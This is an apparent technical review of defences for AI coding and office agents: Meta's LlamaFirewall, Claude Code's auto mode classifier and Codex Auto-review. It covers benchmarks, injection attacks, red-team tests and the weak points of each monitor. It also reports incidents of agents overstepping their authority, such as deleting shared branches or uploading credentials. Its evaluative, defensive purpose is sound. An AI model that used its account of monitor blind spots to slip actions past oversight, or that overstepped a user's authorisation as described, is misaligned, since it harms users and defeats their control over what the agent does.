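Meta tested both components on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the work, ten models served as the agent and Llama 4 Maverick was the auditor. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) gives the results for each component.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
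|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| PromptGuard | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

AlignmentCheck alone stops about 84% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, compared with 57% for PromptGuard. When added to PromptGuard, it stops about 77% of the attacks that PromptGuard misses, so those attacks seem to be slightly harder for AlignmentCheck to catch too.

With both running, the agents completed 42.7% of their tasks. This figure and the 1.75% can't be compared with the Sanitizer's results, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the Sanitizer with a single agent, and 57.7% of attacks on that agent succeeded when it was undefended. Attacks on Meta's undefended agents succeeded much less often.

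On Meta's private datasets, PromptGuard caught 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and AlignmentCheck caught 83% at 2.5%. This reverses their order on AgentDojo, probably because each private dataset was built for the component it tested, and PromptGuard's contained the explicit jailbreaks it was trained to find. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports a different AgentDojo attack success rate for PromptGuard, 3.3%, compared with 13.7% for the next best classifier. The difference between 3.3% and 7.5% may come from the threshold used, since a stricter one stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless pages.

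### PromptGuard on real tool results

These numbers date from spring 2025, and PromptGuard did worse in later tests. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen classifiers on the kind of text an agent's tools return. Without using a language model, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and τ-bench, once in a clean environment and once with injections planted. Any result that differed between the two runs had to contain planted text. Liu then set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the clean results.

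At that setting, the larger PromptGuard 2 model caught 69.4% of injections on AgentDojo and 57.9% on τ-bench, and the smaller one caught about 61% on both. These rates are well below 97.5%, and Liu considers them upper bounds because the attacks were fixed and the thresholds were chosen on the test data. On BIPIA, an older benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to coding questions, the larger model caught only 10.4%.

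Liu's explanation is that a classifier works on text that resembles its training data. AgentDojo's attacks address the model directly, as jailbreaks do. Many of BIPIA's attacks ask for an unrelated but harmless task, or for a change in how the model answers. Nearly every classifier missed most of the attacks that asked for unrelated tasks. The best classifier on both agent benchmarks, a 2026 model from Horizon-Labs, was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions. It caught 82.2% of the injections on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench.

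PromptGuard's main strength is that it rarely raises false alarms. At its default threshold, the larger model flagged 0.6% of clean AgentDojo results and none on τ-bench, and would have interrupted 2.1% of AgentDojo's tasks. Some older classifiers would have interrupted more than half. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, ran the PromptGuard scanner from LlamaFirewall 1.0.3 on three AgentDojo banking tasks and found that it changed no outcome. The test had only 12 runs in each condition, too few to estimate reliably how often the scanner helps.

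A first filter that takes little compute and seldom raises a false alarm is worth having even if it misses a third of attacks, but the auditor then has to catch that third.

### AlignmentCheck on its own

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, tested AlignmentCheck without PromptGuard, using GPT-4o as the underlying model. Across four kinds of attack on AgentDojo, the average success rate fell from 15.6% to 1.7%. The success rate of the strongest kind fell from 47.7% to 4.3%. These results are good independent support for Meta's finding that the auditor stops most attacks of this type.

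AlignmentCheck did worse on Agent Security Bench, where attack success fell from 31.0% to 13.8%. That benchmark gives the agent the attacker's tool, so the rates are a poor guide to real risk. In one failure, a user wanted to compare the past performance of some investment portfolios, and the agent followed an injection and tried to create an account. AlignmentCheck judged this "not directly aligned with the task" but allowed the call on the grounds that the agent might be creating the account to reach a system with the necessary data.

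Ji and colleagues also wrote an adaptive attack, which raised the success rate against AlignmentCheck about fourfold, from 0.84% to 3.37%. That rate is still low, but they didn't try to make the attack as strong as possible.

The auditor's judgement also depends on how a developer words its prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tried four prompts for a language model acting as a judge of injections. With the least sensitive prompt, the judge caught 11% of indirect injections and had a false positive rate of 1.4%. With the most sensitive, it caught 93% and had a false positive rate of 18.9%. That judge wasn't AlignmentCheck, but AlignmentCheck is also a prompted model, so its published rates may not hold if a developer edits the examples in its prompt or swaps the model behind it.

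### What the auditor costs

Ji and colleagues measured the effect of auditing on AgentDojo's tasks with no attack present. Each cell gives the figure without AlignmentCheck, then with it.

| Environment | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% → 75.0% | 9,534 → 16,632 | 5.0 → 8.9 |
| Travel | 70.0% → 75.0% | 12,900 → 26,353 | 8.1 → 23.6 |
| Banking | 93.8% → 75.0% | 3,216 → 6,829 | 2.7 → 7.5 |
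| Slack | 90.5% → 85.7% | 4,149 → 13,948 | 3.7 → 19.4 |
| All | 80.4% → 77.3% | 8,020 → 16,438 | 5.0 → 14.0 |

The loss of benign utility is three tasks out of 97, mostly in banking, where the agent completed 12 of 16 tasks instead of 15. The gain in travel is a single task and could easily be chance.

Auditing doubled token use and almost tripled the time taken. The doubling is about what one would expect, because an agent rereads its whole context at every step, and an auditor that rereads the whole trace at every step does much the same work again. If every step adds a similar amount of text, the total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so audits of long tasks require disproportionately more reading. PromptGuard reads each text once. The Cloud Security Alliance puts its delay at 19.3 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

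In a test at Uber reported in *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared their own detection system with LlamaFirewall on 302 tasks that averaged 28.5 tool calls each. LlamaFirewall caught 8 of 42 attacks and flagged 40 of 260 harmless tasks. It cost $0.46 and took 94 seconds per task, compared with about one cent and 11 seconds on AgentDojo. However, Li and colleagues describe LlamaFirewall as Llama Guard 3, a content moderator, combined with some rules. That description matches neither PromptGuard nor AlignmentCheck, so the test isn't good evidence against the auditor.

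### Should the auditor read the agent's reasoning?

A developer could avoid some of this overhead by showing the auditor only the user's request and the proposed tool calls. Meta's main argument for including the reasoning is that the auditor can then catch a hijacked goal "before actions are taken", as *About LlamaFirewall* puts it, because an agent usually writes about what it is going to do before it does it.

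In the chat-history attack, the agent's reasoning gives an early sign because planning a beach trip doesn't require a summary of old conversations. The auditor can halt the agent while it is still writing that summary. A checker that reads only the request and the tool calls could catch the attack one step later, when the agent proposes to contact the attacker's server at an address that is unrelated to travel and contains the user's conversation. If that checker works, the earlier warning stops the attack a few seconds sooner but protects no additional data. Early warning is more valuable when the call doesn't reveal its purpose, for example because the checker can't read what is in the address, or when the harm doesn't involve a tool call.

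Li and colleagues argue that security software needs an agent's reasoning to determine why the agent did something. Uber's system collects this reasoning from employees' machines, along with prompts, tool calls and results. In their example, an agent is asked to summarise a ticket from Jira, a task tracker, but instead reads the machine's login keys and contacts a web server. Here too, the prompt and the calls would be enough to flag the behaviour. They measured the effect of removing their detector's access to source code, threat reports or company policies, but didn't test removing the reasoning.

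A better argument, I would have thought, concerns false alarms.

 

An agent might send the user's dates and budget to an unfamiliar address because a hotel takes its bookings through another company. The call by itself looks like a leak, but the agent's explanation could show that it isn't.

The passport attack exploits the same weakness. If the agent accepts the travel site's instruction, its reasoning will probably state that completing the plan requires the customer's documents. This repeats the attacker's claim in the agent's words, and it may mislead the auditor as it misled the agent. The auditor can't distinguish it from the honest explanation about the hotel from the reasoning alone, because both rest on text from a website. An auditor that didn't see the reasoning would have the simpler task of judging whether a user who asked for a trip plan wants passport scans sent to an unknown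 address. If the user had also asked the agent to book the trip, that judgment would be hard with or without the reasoning.

In the account-creation case, the auditor appears to have produced a bad excuse itself, which suggests that leaving out the agent's reasoning wouldn't remove every such excuse.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) measured a similar trade-off with Jev, a model trained to make calibrated decisions, meaning that its probabilities should match how often it is right. The paper uses Jev to detect failures of AI systems, a task it wasn't specifically trained for. In one test, attackers tried to make a model answer "access granted" without the right code. That answer is a failure only if the input wasn't the code, so a detector that reads only the output lacks the fact it needs. Adding the attacker's input supplied that fact and raised Jev's F1 score, which combines precision and recall,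 from 0.095 to 0.716. But the attacker's text also swayed Jev, lowering its AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random failure above a random non-failure, from 0.953 to 0.915.

Part of the gain depends on the choice of threshold, so the loss may not be as small by comparison as it looks. Without the input, Jev gave the typical failure a probability of 0.40, just under the threshold of 0.5, and a lower threshold would have caught many of these failures. The test also used an attacker's own words, whereas an auditor reads an agent's version of them, which may be more convincing.

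AlignmentCheck audits the whole trace, so its results can't show how much the agent's reasoning contributes. By contrast, in the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the classifier that approves actions doesn't read the agent's reasoning.

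## Claude Code auto mode: a classifier that does not read the agent's reasoning

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine, and it originally asked the developer to approve nearly every action. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, hands most of these approvals to a second model, the transcript classifier. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not what the agent writes about those calls or what the tools return. Meta's AlignmentCheck, by contrast, audits the whole trace.

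Anthropic built auto mode because of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many permission prompts stop reading them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, gives a figure of 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a careful reader would accept nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. Many users had also stopped seeing prompts, because a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

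In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Neither case involved an attacker. The agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks, describes this as a problem of authorisation, because an agent can complete a task competently and still do damage through steps the user never authorised.

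Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. Because a block stops a call regardless of what prompted it, the classifier also defends against prompt injection.

### From tool call to decision

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches", as a user did in one of the logged incidents. The agent might first search the project for notes on which branches are still in use. Tools that only read or search can't change anything, so they are on a fixed allowlist and their calls run immediately.

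This first tier also includes any rules the developer has written to allow particular commands. Auto mode keeps narrow rules, such as one for running the project's tests, but suspends those that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

The agent might then update a list of branches in the project's documentation. Edits to files inside the project folder form the second tier and also run without a check, because the developer can review them later in version control. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, makes an exception for a small set of protected files, including Claude Code's own configuration.

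Finally, the agent proposes a command to delete every branch on the shared server whose name matches a pattern. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine belong to the third tier, which goes to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs. If it does, it reads the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first. The classifier blocks a call only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can clear a false alarm but can't catch anything the first let through.

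Anthropic says auto mode would block this deletion. The request was vague, the command can't be undone, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

The agent receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. For example, it might delete only the local branches or ask the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March the agent received a reason for each block. In most sessions it now receives only the phrase "Blocked by classifier", so it has less information for choosing an alternative.

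A separate probe scans tool results for injected instructions before the agent reads them. It adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request but, unlike the Sanitizer, doesn't delete anything. To succeed, an injection has to get past the probe, hijack the agent and lead it to propose a call that the classifier accepts.

### Rules, exceptions and the trust boundary

The classifier's prompt is a fixed template with three parts that users can change: the block rules, the exceptions to them, and a description of the environment that the user trusts.

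In March, Anthropic's default list had more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security (for example by switching off logs), run code from unfamiliar sources, bypass review, or interfere with other people's work. Under the template, the classifier should judge a command by its real effect. This includes evaluating the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs, and treating a chain of commands as one action.

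The default exceptions are narrow. For example, they let the agent install software packages that the project already lists and push (send) changes to the session's working branch in a shared copy of the project.

A description of the environment defines what the classifier trusts. By default, this includes only the project folder and the servers the project was connected to when the session started. The classifier treats everything else as external, including the company's other projects and its cloud storage. In its configuration guide, Anthropic advises users to describe their trusted systems in plain prose, as they would to a new engineer. Adding a company's own code servers resolves the most common false positives. Claude Code ignores such entries in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions.

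In another logged incident, the agent prepared to post a script on a public code-sharing site to share it for debugging. Auto mode would block this as data exfiltration, because the user might consider the script confidential.

The classifier also has to distinguish authorisation from relevance. Deleting branches on a shared server is relevant to "clean up old branches", so an auditor that looks only for a change of goal would probably allow it. Under the template, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared copy, but "force-push this branch" does. The template treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

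In a similar incident, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest-looking name on a shared cluster. The user had authorised a cancellation, but not of that job, which might have belonged to someone else.

### Why the classifier reads so little

Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier.

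Auto mode removes tool results from the classifier's input because an instruction planted in them could mislead the classifier as well as the agent. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs them, since a call that sends the project's passwords to an outside address conflicts with the user's request regardless of what prompted it.

Anthropic settled on giving the classifier user messages and tool calls after testing other inputs. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. With only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested.

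These results only weakly support leaving out the reasoning. Anthropic gives no figures for the alternatives, and the test set is small. The version that did worse received both the agent's messages and the tool results, so the test can't show whether the messages, the tool results or both made it worse.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up, and the call looks the same either way. Anthropic accepts this drawback to make the classifier more resistant to injections.

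The same loss of information led to another block rule. An agent may store a folder's name in a variable and then delete whatever the variable refers to. If the name came only from the output of an earlier command, the classifier cannot determine what the agent is about to delete. Since version 2.1.205, it has blocked forced deletions of this kind by default. The agent can retry with the full path written in the command, which shows the target but still not how the agent found it.

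Anthropic has since restored some of the missing information. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for any and gives the classifier the result. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project, and developers' own code can attach notes to tool results for the classifier to read. This information comes from the application or the developer, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

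### Error rates and mistaken consent

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic measured them on three datasets: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts at data exfiltration, many of them disguised.

| | False positives, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic exfiltration |
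|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On the real calls, the second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to 40. It also allowed some dangerous calls that the first stage had flagged, including 39 of the 1,000 exfiltration attempts and five or six of the 52 overeager actions. Using the first stage alone would be safer, but it would flag roughly one harmless call in twelve.

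Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". The classifier missed nine of only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified that the command would overwrite history or delete something, but mistook a related statement by the user for permission. When one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes awaiting review), the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier applied that approval to the new action. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but found no change whose benefits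 outweighed its drawbacks.

This is hard because people rarely list everything an agent may do. A developer who says "clean up the PR" might well accept a force-push. The classifier has to estimate from very few words how much the developer has permitted, and a stricter reading would bring back many of the permission prompts that auto mode is meant to remove.

Agents also depend heavily on explicit limits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that discusses the 500-task benchmark, reports that Claude Code took unrequested actions in none of the runs whose prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do. Without that statement, the rate rose to 17.1%. This figure measures the agent's behaviour, so its closeness to the classifier's 17% miss rate is a coincidence.

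*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts that were deliberately unclear about permission. The prompts involved running servers and software deployments, and each gave a clear goal but left the target, the extent or the risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

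Part of the problem was that edits to files inside the project, the second tier, never reached the classifier. These made up 93 of the 253 actions. When the agent had to clean up old resources and the usual command-line tool wasn't available, it often edited the files that record the state of those resources instead. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the harmful actions in these clean-up tasks. Editing these files can have the same effect as running a dangerous command, so the developer may review the edit too late to prevent harm.

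The classifier did little better on the 160 actions it did read. It missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked the other 29.7%. It also blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these requests a block was almost no indication of whether an action was harmful.

Ji and colleagues reasonably say that their result comes from a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They chose cases where consent was unclear, whereas ordinary work contains many clearer ones. They also tested an early version, and people could disagree with some of their judgements about what an ambiguous request permits. Still, their results fit Anthropic's own account of the misses. Anthropic had warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it lacked information about the environment.

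### Harm inside the code that a command runs

Even clear consent doesn't protect the user if a command does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to run `make migrate`, which is supposed to update a database but in this project also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because the agent was doing exactly what the user had asked.

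The template tells the classifier to look beyond the literal text of a command. The classifier can do this for code the agent wrote during the session, because that code appears in a tool call. If the code was already in the project, the classifier doesn't see it, even if the agent reads it first, because the contents come back as a tool result, which the classifier doesn't receive.

Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this type, in which a tool that the user wants to run also deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe versions.

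They then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper. It runs each command in an isolated container with no network access and records what changes. A language model reads a short report of the changes along with the user's task, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. With the same agent and approving model, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and false blocks fell to 2.0%. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

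Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their rates don't apply to auto mode as Anthropic ships it. But no model can tell a dangerous command from its harmless counterpart if it reads the same text for both.

An approver that sees the tool results can still block many safe actions. In a version of Caper without the report of changes, the approver received the full dialogue, including shortened tool results. Harm fell to 17.6%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Evidence of what a command did was much more useful than additional text about it. However, Caper can't undo effects outside its container, so it couldn't test an email by sending it. Wu and colleagues also didn't test Caper against an attacker who knew about the system and hid the harm until later.

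### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

Auto mode replaces a person who might have refused a dangerous command, so its misses have to be compared with that person's. In the August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reports an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

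The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The classifier, which judged the same commands, blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person reviewing the commands that the classifier allowed would have caught only six of the 116, so adding this review would have helped very little.

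Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The gap is so large that auto mode very probably catches more than a person who clicks through prompts out of habit. It is weaker evidence about careful developers, because the testers worked in a test environment and had little to lose, while someone whose own database is at risk might read more closely. The experiment also left out harmless commands, so the 89% has to be read alongside the false positive rate from March.

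A more specific reason to expect a lower catch rate in real work is that the vendor's command replaced whatever the agent had proposed, so it probably had little to do with the tester's request. The classifier's typical miss is a dangerous action closely related to the request, and a substituted command would seldom test that.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some manually approved and some run in auto mode. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm at the level of deleting rows from a production database, without an explicit request, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

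This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production work by hand, so users who follow this advice put the most dangerous tasks in the manual group. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of serious harm in ordinary use.

### Attacks from outside testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had two outside organisations attack it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, along with advice, and withheld another set. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public.

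On the attacks that Apollo had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across these and the attacks Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the held-back attacks also started at 12%, their miss rate would have fallen to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic.

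The second organisation, Trajectory Labs, tested complete agents against indirect prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the work but didn't receive the attacks. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to an irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud. The test included OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which has its own automatic reviewer, Auto-review.

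| Model | Permission mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each |
| Anthropic's latest models, average | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The zero attack success rate with auto mode is a good result for Claude Code as a whole but weak evidence about the classifier, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with all checks off. If the 0.09% success rate without checks is an average over the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had only two attacks left to stop. Auto-review, by contrast, was associated with a fall from 137 successful attacks to 42. The comparison between the two products mostly reflects the difference between the underlying models.

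The comparison has other limits. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model tested, but no one had adapted them to auto mode or Auto-review. In the browser tasks, both agents used a simple browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, without the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results should be read as measuring the models, not a full deployment. The GPT model ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort.

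The versions were Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5. According to a footnote, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review in the week before the announcement, which could change the results.

According to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed in August 2026 that a malicious web page could get Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed.

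### Firmer rules and a wider rollout

Some of the changes Anthropic announced in August take decisions about consent away from the classifier. Under the March design, a clear request from the user could override a block. Data exfiltration is now subject to a hard denial, which applies even if the user requests it. A user who wants to send code or secrets outside has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own hard denials.

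A hard denial removes the risk that the classifier will mistake a vague remark for permission to send data out. But the classifier still has to recognise that a call would send data out, and it missed 5.7% of the synthetic attempts in March. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic's guide recommends a deny rule in the permission settings, which is deterministic and blocks a matching call before the classifier reads it.

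Under new data-sharing rules, the classifier considers what the data is and where it is going. Confidential code may go to the team's private repository but not to a public one. A private repository is not automatically safe for passwords or personal data. To apply these rules, auto mode checks whether a push's destination is public, private or trusted. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do.

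Users can also set limits in conversation. If a developer writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the developer lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that the reason for it no longer applies. But the classifier finds this instruction by rereading the transcript, which Claude Code shortens in long sessions to save space. The message containing the instruction may then be lost, whereas a deny rule would still apply.

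Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. A newer version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* extends the default to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions in general, from version 2.1.283 onwards. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans. The published test results cover only Claude Code. A general assistant sends more messages and handles more documents, and those actions often have no version history from which to undo a mistake.

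Some of the customers Anthropic chose to feature already treat messages differently from other actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts contained a denial. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, though false alarms alone could produce a similar share in long sessions. An engineer at Gusto turns auto mode off when working on production systems and checks each call by hand.

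## Codex Auto-review: judging actions that leave the sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, depends less on a model's judgement than Claude Code's auto mode does. It runs commands in a sandbox, where the operating system controls which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. Most commands that stay within the sandbox run without any check on their meaning. The agent must ask permission to go outside it. By default the user answers these requests, but since April 2026 users have been able to hand them to a second model, Auto-review.

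### What Codex can do without asking

The *Sandbox* page of OpenAI's Codex documentation describes three modes. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but has to ask before editing them or running commands. In workspace-write mode, the usual choice for work on a developer's own machine, it can also edit files and run routine commands in the workspace. Full-access mode removes the limits.

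The workspace consists of the current folder and the machine's temporary folders. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default, and a few folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's version history. The agent can still search the web, but it normally gets results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of loading live pages. This lowers the risk of injected instructions but doesn't remove it.

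Any program that a command starts inherits the same limits. If a test script contains hidden code that tries to upload a file, the upload fails, even if no model has read the script.

The default limits restrict reading less than writing or sending data. An agent might open a file of passwords but have no way to send it anywhere. In a later version of the documentation, OpenAI explains how users can block the agent from reading particular files.

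Given the previous section's request to "clean up old branches", Codex can search the project for notes on the branches and update a list of them without asking. It has to ask before deleting branches on the shared server, which requires the network, or deleting the local copies, which changes `.git`.

Without a sandbox, Codex would request approval far more often. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025, so users had to approve nearly every command, including reads, or give the agent full access.

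### Why OpenAI added a second agent

Even with a sandbox, the remaining approval requests can lead users to weaken their own protection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users switch to full access and others approve commands they don't understand. Users can also write rules that let commands starting with certain text run outside the sandbox. Inside OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command starting with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

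Trębacz and colleagues give the decision to a separate agent because the main agent's training rewards it for finishing the task, which pressures it to treat approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether one proposed action should run, and developers can test and improve it separately.

### From request to decision

OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the kinds of request that go to the reviewer:

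- a shell command that asks to run outside the sandbox
- a network request that the sandbox or a policy has blocked
- an edit to a file outside the folders where the agent may write
- a call to an app or MCP tool that needs approval, because of the tool's labels or the user's settings
- a visit to a new website with Codex's browser tool

When Codex wants to control a desktop application, the request still goes to the user.

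A hijacked agent can't skip approval for a shell command that needs the network, because the command fails inside the sandbox. For apps and MCP tools, Codex always requires approval if a tool is labeled "destructive", but the label comes from the tool itself. A tool that deletes records but lacks the label might therefore run without review, unless the user's settings require it.

The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results. The transcript leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. Auto-review therefore receives less than AlignmentCheck and more than Claude Code's classifier.

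The additional information can help the reviewer judge an action. If the agent wants to cancel job "abc123", for example, the reviewer may be able to see that the name came from a list of the user's own jobs. The reviewer can also make read-only checks, such as opening a script before approving the command that runs it, though OpenAI says the reviewer rarely does this. But tool results can contain planted instructions, and the agent's updates can contain misleading justifications. Anthropic withholds both from its classifier for these reasons. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of different inputs, so it isn't clear which choice is better for Codex.

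The reviewer then assesses how risky the action is and how clearly the user has authorised it. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action needs sufficient user authorisation and must not match a rule that forbids it. The policy denies critical-risk actions. The reviewer looks in particular for data exfiltration, attempts to find credentials, lasting changes that weaken security, and destructive actions.

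*Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) includes a sample verdict on an agent's proposed command that would give administrator rights to Codex's account. The reviewer, called "Guardian" in the Codex source code, rates the risk as high and the user's authorisation as low, and denies the command with a short explanation.

Deleting branches on a shared server would probably count as high risk too, since other people may need them. "Clean up old branches" is weak authorisation for that, so the reviewer should deny the request. If the user had named the branches and the server, the reviewer should approve it. Assessing risk and authorisation separately makes the decision easier to inspect, but the reviewer still has to judge how much a vague instruction permits, and Claude Code's classifier made most of its mistakes on that judgement.

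If the review breaks down, for example because the software can't interpret the verdict, the action doesn't run. It also doesn't run if the review takes too long, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

### What an approval changes

OpenAI's documentation calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer can't add folders to the workspace, turn on network access for the sandbox or remove the protection from `.git`. It answers only requests that would otherwise go to a person, and the agent's limits stay the same afterwards.

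However, an approved shell command runs outside the sandbox, along with any code it starts. For that command, the user depends on the reviewer's judgement, and code hidden in a script becomes dangerous again.

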